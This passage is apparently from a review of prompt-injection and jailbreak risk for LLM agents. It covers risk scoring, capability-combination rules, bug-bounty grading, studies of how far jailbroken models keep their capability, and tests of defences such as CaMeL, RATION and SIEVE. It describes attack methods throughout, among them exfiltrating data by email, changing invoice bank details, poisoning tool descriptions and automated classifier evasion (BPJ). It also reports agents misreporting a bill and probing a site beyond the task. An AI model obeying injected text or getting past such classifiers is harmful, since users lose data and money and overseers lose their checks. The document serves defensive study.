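The risk is this likelihood multiplied by the impact. Each is rated low (1), moderate (2) or high (3), so the risk runs from 1 to 9.

The case study is about OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. A developer who runs a small online booking service uses it to answer customers' emails, run commands and query the live database. In one scenario, a customer sends an email intended to steal other customers' data. The attacker has to take control of the agent and also get the data out.

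| Scenario | Controls | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data | None | High | High | 9 |
| Theft of customer data | Sandbox without network access | High | High | 9 |
| Theft of customer data | Sandbox, email allow-list and output clean-up | Low | High | 3 |
| Booking service overloaded | None | High | High | 9 |
| Booking service overloaded | Limits on database queries | Low | High | 3 |
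| Bookings corrupted by mistake | None | Moderate | High | 6 |
| Bookings corrupted by mistake | Read-only database access | Low | High | 3 |

The sandbox alone did not lower the risk of data theft, because the agent's email and chat tools run outside it. The risk fell only when the developer also restricted who the agent could email and removed links from its replies that could carry data out. The attacker remained likely to take control of the agent throughout, since the agent is supposed to read customers' emails. A filter that counts signals would therefore give the malicious email the same score under all three sets of controls.

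The attacker in this scenario is a customer, so if the allow-list included every customer, the agent could still send the stolen data to the attacker in a reply.

The last scenario involves no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and it mistakenly cancels the paid ones too. No count of attack signals could predict this mistake, but an assessment of what the agent can do to the database would cover it. Read-only access would prevent the damage, but it would also prevent the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings.

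These ratings are expert judgements, so a risk of 3 doesn't mean a third of the losses expected at 9. The choice of impact rating can also change the score. Van hamme and colleagues rated accidental damage to the bookings as only moderate, but the method uses the highest impact across all sources of threat. With the moderate rating, the risk in the last scenario would fall from 4 to 2 instead of from 6 to 3. They also note that the formula may understate the risk when several moderately likely paths interact.

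### Dangerous combinations of capabilities

Some capabilities are dangerous mainly in combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent collect the private data and send it out.

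Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote the post because people were using MCP to connect tools from different makers. Each tool can seem harmless, but together they may complete the trifecta, and sometimes a single tool completes it. For example, GitHub's official MCP server could read public reports that anyone can write, access private code, and publish changes that would expose that code. Willison lists similar flaws in more than a dozen products since 2023. He says the companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave, but people who combine tools themselves have no company to do this for them.

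He distrusts products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". If an attacker sends 50 different attacks and a filter has an independent 95 percent chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 92 percent.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

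- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

The third property in Meta's rule is broader than Willison's, so the rule covers the invoice attack, which the original trifecta doesn't cover. The attack steals money by changing payment details, which changes the state of a system without sending out any private data.

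Meta describes an email assistant with all three properties. A spam message could make it forward the contents of the inbox to an attacker. The developer can remove any one property. The assistant could read only emails from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. A travel assistant that reads the web and holds a customer's details can keep doing both if the customer confirms every booking. An agent's properties can also change during a session. For example, it can search the internet first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

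The Rule of Two is also a count, but the things it counts are conditions that an attack needs, not signs that an attack is happening. If each property is 1 when present and 0 when absent, the worst attacks are possible only when

A × B × C = 1

The product stays the same if the agent gains a tenth source of private data, but falls to zero if the agent loses any one of the properties. An attacker can't change the result by rewording an email. However, the rule rates the agent, not the input, so it gives the poem and the invoice the same score. It can support the second step of the procedure but can't replace the other steps.

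Meta presents the rule as protection against only the most harmful injections. An agent with two of the properties can still give its user false information, and a person who is supposed to check its actions may approve them without reading them. The agent can also cause harm through its own mistakes.

### How companies grade reported attacks

Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws already judge injections largely by their consequences. In Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems, an injection is "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, it is "important". An injection that only influences what the model writes gets neither grade, and Microsoft assesses it separately as a content issue. In February and March 2026, Microsoft ran a bounty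 programme for its Copilot assistant, seeking flaws with "direct and demonstrable impact" on customers' security. It paid between $250 and $30,000, but only for flaws graded critical or important.

Google's AI reward programme, which opened in October 2025, pays according to the effect of an attack and the importance of the product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that an attack that changes a victim's account or data can earn up to $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. Theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in both. The programme excludes injections and jailbreaks that are only content issues. Google's general definition of abuse also depends on consequences. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a feature that can cause "unexpected damage to a user or platform" when somebody uses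 it in an unexpected way.

OpenAI (2026) rewards reports of outside text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least half the time. Reports of other harmful actions by agents must show "plausible and material harm". The programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs private programmes for particular dangers such as biological weapons.

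These rules do not fully separate severity from likelihood. A stolen inbox is equally damaging whether or not its owner had to click first, but Microsoft gives the attack a lower grade if a click was necessary. OpenAI's 50 percent requirement makes reports easier to verify, but it would exclude an attack that works one time in five, which would succeed about 200 times if sent to 1,000 people. An operator who uses such grades in a filter should therefore not multiply them by a likelihood that includes the same factors.

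Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks and harmful content from its security bounty and takes reports of them at a separate address. The division makes sense because a jailbreak of a chat model usually doesn't affect other users' accounts or data, so its severity depends on what the model tells the attacker.

### When the capability is knowledge

A chat model without tools can supply knowledge but can't move money, so the harm depends on how much its answer adds to what the person could already find. OpenAI's bounty rules exclude jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. Microsoft's content rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cover information not readily available to the public.

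Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks uses the same principle. It grades four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. The sum of the grades determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops and the level is 0, however easy the jailbreak is to find or use.

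Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today, a jailbreak that produces the same answer scores 0 because every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing from the model's answer.

Above zero, the scale has the usual weakness of a sum, which is that high grades on lesser factors can outweigh a severe new capability. Suppose each of the four grades runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that adds little to existing tools, and so gets a 1 for capability, totals 13 if it gets full marks on everything else. One that gives experts a severe new capability totals only 4 if it is narrow, laborious and secret. Anthropic partly corrects for this by letting reviewers raise, but not lower, the final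 level. They can raise it when, for example, one answer reveals a critical flaw in widely used software.

According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on the scale with Anthropic. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a counterpart to CVSS that grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

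Anthropic also sorts requests by capability. It trained classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 to distinguish four kinds of cybersecurity work. Prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk uses, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, are part of legitimate security testing, but the classifiers should block them until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users. Low-risk uses include finding flaws that other available tools can already find. Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws, should pass. The classifiers still block many low-risk requests and some benign ones because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin. Scoring by capability therefore still requires a tradeoff between false alarms and missed attacks.

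Evidence from real misuse suggests that the kind of help an attacker seeks matters more than how many kinds they seek. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. It matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, which are steps in a cyberattack, such as stealing passwords, rather than ways of wording a prompt. It also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (0.27), accounting for about 7 percent of the variation.

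The highest-scoring account, with 100, belonged to the espionage campaign that split its work into subtasks for Claude Code. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. It stood out because its software let the model carry out many stages of the attack by itself. Across the accounts, using AI to move from one compromised machine to others was the strongest single sign of high risk. The 54 accounts that did this scored 10.5 points higher on average than the rest.

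Anthropic itself designed the risk score, which combines the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The study therefore shows that counting techniques disagrees with investigators' broader assessment, but it does not show that counting fails to predict measured damage. The study also covered only accounts that Anthropic had caught and could describe in detail.

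### Do complex jailbreaks unlock more?

A jailbreak can get past a model's refusals but still produce a poor answer, for example because the model struggles to read a disguised request. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of quality for 28 jailbreaks, which ranged from single tricks to elaborate combinations. Nineteen used ciphers to disguise the request and the answer, and the other nine used methods such as role play. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards.

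The researchers applied each jailbreak to multiple-choice questions from five scientific tests, which stood in for dangerous biological work. They tested five Claude models and ran the strongest, Opus 4.6, again with maximum reasoning. For every jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

Jailbreaks reduced the performance of Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, by an average of 33.1 percent. Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7 percent, and even when jailbroken it did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. One reason is that stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones can't. The same jailbreak can therefore become more dangerous when a company upgrades its model, even though the jailbreak's text and attack signals stay the same.

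The more text a jailbreak added to the question, the more performance the model lost. This is the opposite of the pattern a count-based score implies, in which more complex attacks are riskier. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 would mean that a longer jailbreak always causes a larger loss. The relationship also held separately among ciphers and among other jailbreaks. Length is only a rough measure of complexity, and Zhu and colleagues did not count techniques, but the result does not support the idea that each additional layer unlocks more knowledge.

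Zhu and colleagues tested whether each jailbreak could get 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifier on three protected models, and compared this with the performance lost. The most effective attack was Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), which automatically searches for text that gets past a safety classifier. It was a clear exception to any simple rule about complexity.

| Jailbreak | Requests that got past the classifier | Performance lost |
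|---|---|---|
| BPJ | 92–100% | under 5% |
| The next best | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | about a third |
| Most others | close to 0% | varied |

The two columns measure likelihood and severity separately. Complex ciphers sometimes got past the classifier nearly as often as BPJ, but the model then gave much worse answers. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the classifier, regardless of how much they reduced the model's performance.

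In *Confidently Wrong*, rewriting injections to lower a detector's score made them less effective. With BPJ, however, versions with very low classifier scores reduced the model's performance no more than versions with high scores did. A company therefore can't assume that an attack that evades its filter will produce a weak answer.

The tests may understate how much capability jailbroken models lose on real tasks. Guessing on a question with four options is right 25 percent of the time, so a model that falls from 65 to 45 percent loses 31 percent of its score but half of its advantage over guessing. Jailbreaks also lower scores more on questions that require reasoning than on those that require recall. In a preliminary experiment with a longer task for an agent, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40 percent. So high scores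 on multiple-choice questions are weaker evidence that a jailbroken model could guide someone through a long project.

### When the text hides the request

The main objection to scoring by capability is that it also starts with reading the text, which may conceal what the attacker wants. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* quotes Microsoft's warning that subtle differences in phrasing can manipulate a model "while leaving little or no obvious trace". An attacker can also split a harmful task into requests that each seem to need only a harmless capability. A classifier that looks for requested capabilities can miss such attacks, as can one that looks for suspicious phrases. BPJ got past a classifier designed to recognise dangerous biology.

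The first step of the procedure is much easier for agents, because the system can read the capability from the proposed action instead of guessing it from the text. An agent that changes a supplier's bank details has to call a tool, and the call specifies the action, the supplier and the new account. Software can check that call before it takes effect, however politely the invoice is worded. Researchers have built several defences on this principle, including CaMeL, RATION and SIEVE.

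OpenAI's guide to agent security recommends comparing each proposed action with the task the agent received. In one example, an agent that processes invoices tries to renew an expiring subscription to a document-signing service. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but renewal would commit the company to a new contract, which was not part of the task. In another example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the code contains instructions to install unapproved software and disable a security test. The code repository's rules can block both changes. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but neither change reaches the finished product.

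Checking actions works less well when the task is vague. If a manager tells the agent to process an invoice and update the supplier's records, a change of bank details falls within the task. The tool call looks the same whether the supplier or a thief requested the change, so somebody still has to call the supplier on a number already on file. Actions that are harmless individually can also be harmful together, as when an accountant's assistant opens one client's file and sends it to another client. The check then has to follow the data from one action to the next.

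Approval can also come too late. OpenAI's guide describes an agent that reads customers' cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply can stop a bad message, but can't undo the agent's access to sensitive records or prevent a leak through another channel the agent is allowed to use. The company has to limit what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

When a chat model has no tools, the harm is in the answer itself, so there is no separate action to check. A second classifier can inspect the answer before the user sees it, which avoids predicting what the request would produce. But the attacker can ask for the answer to be disguised as well, as with the 19 ciphers in the study by Zhu and colleagues, so the classifier still has to detect a capability in text that hides it.

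## How well do capability-based defences work when tested?

A defence that checks what an agent is about to do has to stop attacks without stopping the agent's work. Researchers therefore report both the attack success rate, here the share of attacked runs in which the attack succeeds, and the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes.

### CaMeL: a plan the attacker cannot change

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The second reads emails, web pages and other outside text, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, labels every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks these labels and allows or denies the call. For example, a policy might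 stop the agent from emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an invoice, and the invoice contains a request to change the supplier's bank details. The request in the invoice may affect the summary, but it can't add a call to the payment tool, because CaMeL writes the program before the invoice is read. CaMeL doesn't compute a risk score.

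Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They divided the tools in the AgentDojo benchmark among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9 percent without a defence to 0.2 percent when every agent used CaMeL. The largest drop was for GPT-4.1, from 36.1 to 0.5 percent. None of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might.

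Every attack that beat CaMeL in this test passed from one agent to another. In one case, the coordinating agent copied text from a website into its instructions to a messaging agent, which then treated the attacker's words as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending outside text through a separate channel, after which no attack succeeded.

CaMeL's protection lowered the completion rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. If a search result shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add it, but CaMeL can only follow branches already in the program.

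Agents that operate a graphical interface need plans with far more branches. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that these plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. Their version of CaMeL kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also exploit the branches by putting a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Because plans routinely included a step for closing such notices, the fake one could lead the agent to a malicious website without changing the plan.

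Neither team switched on CaMeL's data policies, so these results measure the protection from the fixed plan alone.

### RATION: limits on what an agent does

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that no check on single actions would catch. An injected log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. RATION therefore also limits how much an agent does during a task.

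RATION takes some limits from the user's request. A language model turns the conditions the user states into rules, for example that emails may go only to Alice, that no transfer may exceed $200, or that the agent may send at most three messages. RATION learns other limits from past runs of similar tasks. It lists the tools those runs used and sets thresholds for tool calls, calls that change data or contact outsiders ("write or execute" calls), and tokens, normally at the 95th percentile of the past runs.

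Ordinary code then checks every proposed call and blocks any that breaks a stated rule or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed a learned threshold, RATION holds it, asks the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. With a threshold of ten write calls, RATION would interrupt the repeated restarts before the 11th, 16th and 23rd, but the agent could continue each time by proposing the restart again. RATION would stop the restarts permanently only if the request stated a limit.

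RATION also counts, but it counts actions rather than attack signals, and ten restarts keep a service offline longer than one. It compares each quantity with its own limit and never adds them together.

### Input detectors on the same tests

Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences on four benchmarks: DTap, AgentDyn, ASB and AgentDojo. DTap covers 14 kinds of work, and an automated red-teaming agent wrote its attacks. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks that require the agent to change its plans, and ASB has tasks from ten professions. The agent being defended used GPT-5.4 on DTap and GPT-4.1 on the others.

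Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate followed by the share of tasks completed without an attack, both in percent. The first three defences are input detectors. Tool Filter restricts the agent to tools chosen in advance based on the user's request.

| Defence | DTap | AgentDyn | AgentDojo | ASB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 80.7 | 53.7 / 68.3 | 62.5 / 86.0 | 46.8 / 77.8 |
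| Prompt Guard 2 | 38.1 / 80.0 | 35.2 / 66.7 | 36.1 / 85.4 | 43.8 / 78.5 |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 26.3 / 56.3 | 1.0 / 1.7 | 9.0 / 50.5 | 37.5 / 80.0 |
| DataSentinel | 21.6 / 45.1 | 20.6 / 15.0 | 19.8 / 52.7 | 39.0 / 80.7 |
| CaMeL | 28.4 / 68.7 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 42.5 | 19.0 / 44.8 |
| Tool Filter | 11.2 / 29.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.4 / 34.5 | 9.5 / 56.8 |
| RATION | 16.5 / 80.4 | 1.4 / 63.3 | 0.0 / 83.6 | 0.0 / 80.0 |

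No input detector did well at both stopping attacks and letting legitimate work through. Prompt Guard 2 hardly interfered with legitimate work, but on DTap it made no measurable difference to attacks. On AgentDyn, ProtectAI-v2 stopped almost every attack but also blocked almost every legitimate task. An agent reads many texts during a task, and a single false alarm may be enough to ruin the task.

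Restricting an agent's actions does not guarantee a better balance between security and usefulness. With Tool Filter or CaMeL, the agent completed none of the harmless AgentDyn tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of other agents, but in this evaluation it was about half that of the undefended agent. The use of GPT-4.1 may partly explain these losses, since stronger models lost less performance in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

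RATION's developers ran this comparison under some conditions that favoured their system. On DTap they used an approximate version of CaMeL, and on ASB they disabled the parts of CaMeL that need manual configuration. RATION also learned its limits from other tasks in the same benchmarks, which gave it information the detectors lacked.

About one attack in six still succeeded against RATION on DTap. The success rate was 4.0 percent in customer service but 39.4 percent in medical work, compared with 48.5 percent in medical work without a defence. RATION doesn't check whether an agent's written answer is correct, which may matter more when the task is to make a diagnosis.

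The researchers chose GPT-4.1 partly because attacks still succeeded against it. Without any defence, the newer GPT-5.4 already held the attack success rate to 0.0 percent on AgentDyn and 0.2 percent on AgentDojo, so a defence could prevent almost nothing there. On the harder DTap, RATION still helped recent models, cutting the average attack success rate over the 14 kinds of work from 58 to 25 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 27 to 13 percent for Kimi K3.

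### Which of RATION's limits did the work?

Du and colleagues switched on the limits one group at a time, using AgentDyn and the telecom part of DTap.

| Limits in force | Attack success, telecom | Attack success, AgentDyn | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Stated limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Also stated totals | 14.7% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
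| Also the list of usual tools | 6.4% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Also learned thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Most of the protection came from conditions in the user's request. The learned thresholds prevented no further attacks in telecom. On AgentDyn they prevented most of the remaining attacks, but the agent's task completion rate fell by about six percentage points.

Learned limits also depend on a representative history. When the researchers replaced the real requests with artificial ones written by GPT-5.4, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 80 to 48 percent on ASB and from 63 to 53 percent on AgentDyn. Attack success changed by less than one point on every benchmark.

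None of these histories contained attacks, but a company's own logs might. RATION's list of usual tools includes every tool that appears in the relevant past runs, so one undetected attack in the logs could put a dangerous tool on the list.

Limits on actions can also prevent harm that involves no attacker. In one test, the user asked for a web page that was missing. The undefended agent responded by probing other parts of the site or taking other unsafe steps in 10 of 12 runs, while the agent with RATION did so in none.

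### SIEVE: a weighted sum in another place

SIEVE, by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), combines a plan with a score. Before the agent starts, a language model draws up the expected tool calls from the user's request, along with the expected source of each argument. If a proposed call matches one expected step and all its arguments are correct, ordinary code approves it without computing a score. SIEVE scores every other call:

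score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − tool risk)

Relevance measures how closely the agent's stated reason resembles the user's request. Necessity is a language model's judgement of whether the task requires the action. Source is the reliability of the information behind the action. Tool risk is a fixed rating: 0.2 for checking a bank balance, 0.3 for sending a direct message, 0.7 for sharing a file and 1.0 for sending money. A high total means the action looks safe. SIEVE approves the action if the total is 0.8 or above, blocks it if the total is 0.5 or below, and otherwise asks the user.

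This is again a weighted sum, applied to actions instead of phrases. SIEVE uses it often. On harmless tasks in AgentLure, a benchmark where agents must work out from context what to do, SIEVE assigned scores to about 57 percent of the actions it monitored.

Possible harm has very little influence on the formula's score. Suppose checking a balance and sending money each get 0.8 for relevance, 0.9 for necessity and 0.5 for their source. Checking the balance scores 0.84 and goes ahead, while sending money scores 0.76 and needs the user's confirmation. But if the language model raises the payment's necessity to 1.0, the payment scores 0.83 and goes ahead without confirmation, despite having the highest possible risk rating.

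An action with full marks for relevance and source needs a necessity score of at least 0.71 for approval if the tool is harmless, and 0.86 if it makes a payment. If those scores were probabilities, the required odds that the action is legitimate would rise from 2.5 to 6, a factor of 2.4. But the loss from a payment can easily be thousands of times greater than the loss from reading a balance. A separate rule to always ask the user about large payments would avoid this problem, because no other signal could outweigh it.

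The small weight limits the damage from a wrong rating. If somebody rated sending money at 0.2 instead of 1.0, the score would rise by only 0.08, but payments that should have scored between 0.72 and 0.80 would no longer need confirmation. The ratings also ignore what a call contains, so a $5 transfer gets the same rating as a $50,000 one, and a direct message gets 0.3 whether it contains a greeting or a customer database.

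SIEVE nonetheless performed well on AgentDojo. The table shows the results for an attack that poses as an important message from the user.

| Model | Attack success without / with SIEVE | Harmless tasks completed without / with SIEVE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41.3% / 0.8% | 89.7% / 87.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.5% / 0.5% | 86.6% / 84.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 32.1% / 1.7% | 82.5% / 80.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20.9% / 1.9% | 72.2% / 66.0% |

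Liang and colleagues also tested the input detector ProtectAI-v2 with DeepSeek-V3.1. It reduced the same attack's success rate to 7.6 percent, but the agent completed only 53.6 percent of harmless tasks. Du and colleagues found a similar loss of usefulness with GPT-4.1.

The low attack success rates with SIEVE don't show that its risk ratings for tools work. When the researchers removed the necessity judgement, attack success against Kimi K2 rose from 0.53 to 4.95 percent, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 82.5 to 66.5 percent. Removing any of the other signals also made attacks more successful, but each time the researchers also raised the weight of necessity from 0.70 to 0.78, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

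### Harm within ordinary permissions

In the public competition, one attacker's goal was to make an agent mark an urgent email as read and leave it out of a summary. An agent that manages an inbox needs permission to do both. RATION would count the marking as one more write call, probably well within the usual number. CaMeL could prevent the marking if the plan didn't include it, but the model that reads the emails also writes the summary, so the attacker's text could still make it omit the message.

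*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives a similar example, in which text in a research paper makes an AI reviewer judge the paper too favourably. The reviewer calls no unauthorised tool, so defences such as CaMeL have nothing to block. Damianakis and Psounis add that CaMeL depends on correctly written policies, and that data transfers that are individually permitted may still be harmful in combination.

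An attacker can also change a detail of an action that the user did request. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built a benchmark of 90 such cases. In one, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user tells it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in their evidence. The buyer can present the higher amount as an instruction, or through a false statement about the refund policy, the payment system or the amount already approved.

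Across five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0 percent of the time without a defence and 15.4 percent of the time with a defence that checked tool calls against a policy. The policy made little difference because the agent was using the right tool for the right task. A defence that detects and removes injected text reduced the success rate of attacks phrased as goals to 2.4 percent, but false claims about the current situation still succeeded 12.1 percent of the time. Input detectors and action policies therefore share a weakness to this kind of attack.

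The remedy is to specify where each important value must come from. RATION doesn't do this, since it sets no limits on values the agent discovers during the task. SIEVE can require the refund amount to come from a particular field of the order record, and its code would detect a mismatch if the agent used the buyer's figure. But the mismatch would then feed into the weighted score, and the refund could still be approved.

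On AgentLure, 19 of 320 attacks succeeded against SIEVE. Liang and colleagues found that all 19 succeeded because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, such as a calendar event, and the attacker had replaced those instructions. One altered event told the agent to share a budget file with an outsider. There was no authentic copy of the event to compare it with, so even the user might not have recognised the change.

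### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests replay fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an automated attacker that adapts its attacks based only on whether earlier attempts worked. PIGuard, an input classifier, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0 percent of the adapted attacks succeeded. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks on this agent near zero, but only Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy, did the same against adapted attacks. Progent was less effective on DTap, where 31.1 percent of attacks succeeded against it in the tests by Du and colleagues, compared with 38.7 percent without a defence.

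Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request named no action and left the agent to do whatever a document said. Such a request gives a policy little to enforce.

A sound policy fixed in advance has an advantage over a detector, because an attacker who knows the policy still can't make the agent break it. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) explains that the attacker can at most steer the agent among the actions the policy allows. The hard part is choosing the policy. When language models chose it, adaptive attackers succeeded in around 10 percent of banking scenarios, but in none of the scenarios from three other areas.

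Liang and colleagues gave an attacker SIEVE's scoring rules and thresholds, along with a record of how it had handled the original attack. Attack success on AgentLure rose only from 5.9 to 7.5 percent. But the attacker could rewrite each attack just once, so the result is only weak evidence of how SIEVE would perform against an attacker who keeps trying.

A harder test of RATION used attackers who knew how it worked and had up to 200 runs per telecom task. Attack success rose from 6.4 percent to 12.0 percent with one method and 15.7 percent with another. The same attacks often succeeded against other defences, and against CaMeL they succeeded 47.0 and 38.0 percent of the time. These figures may understate how vulnerable the other defences are, because the attackers had adapted only to RATION.

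All the successful attacks by these two methods altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run and let the attackers adapt again, their success rate fell to 1.2 percent. Companies that control their own tools can do the same, but it is harder for people who connect MCP tools written by strangers.

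In one of these attacks, a tool's description contained a false billing rule to round amounts up. The agent's tool calls were all legitimate. It looked up the right customer with the right tool and found a bill of $75.89, but it told the user that the bill was $80.
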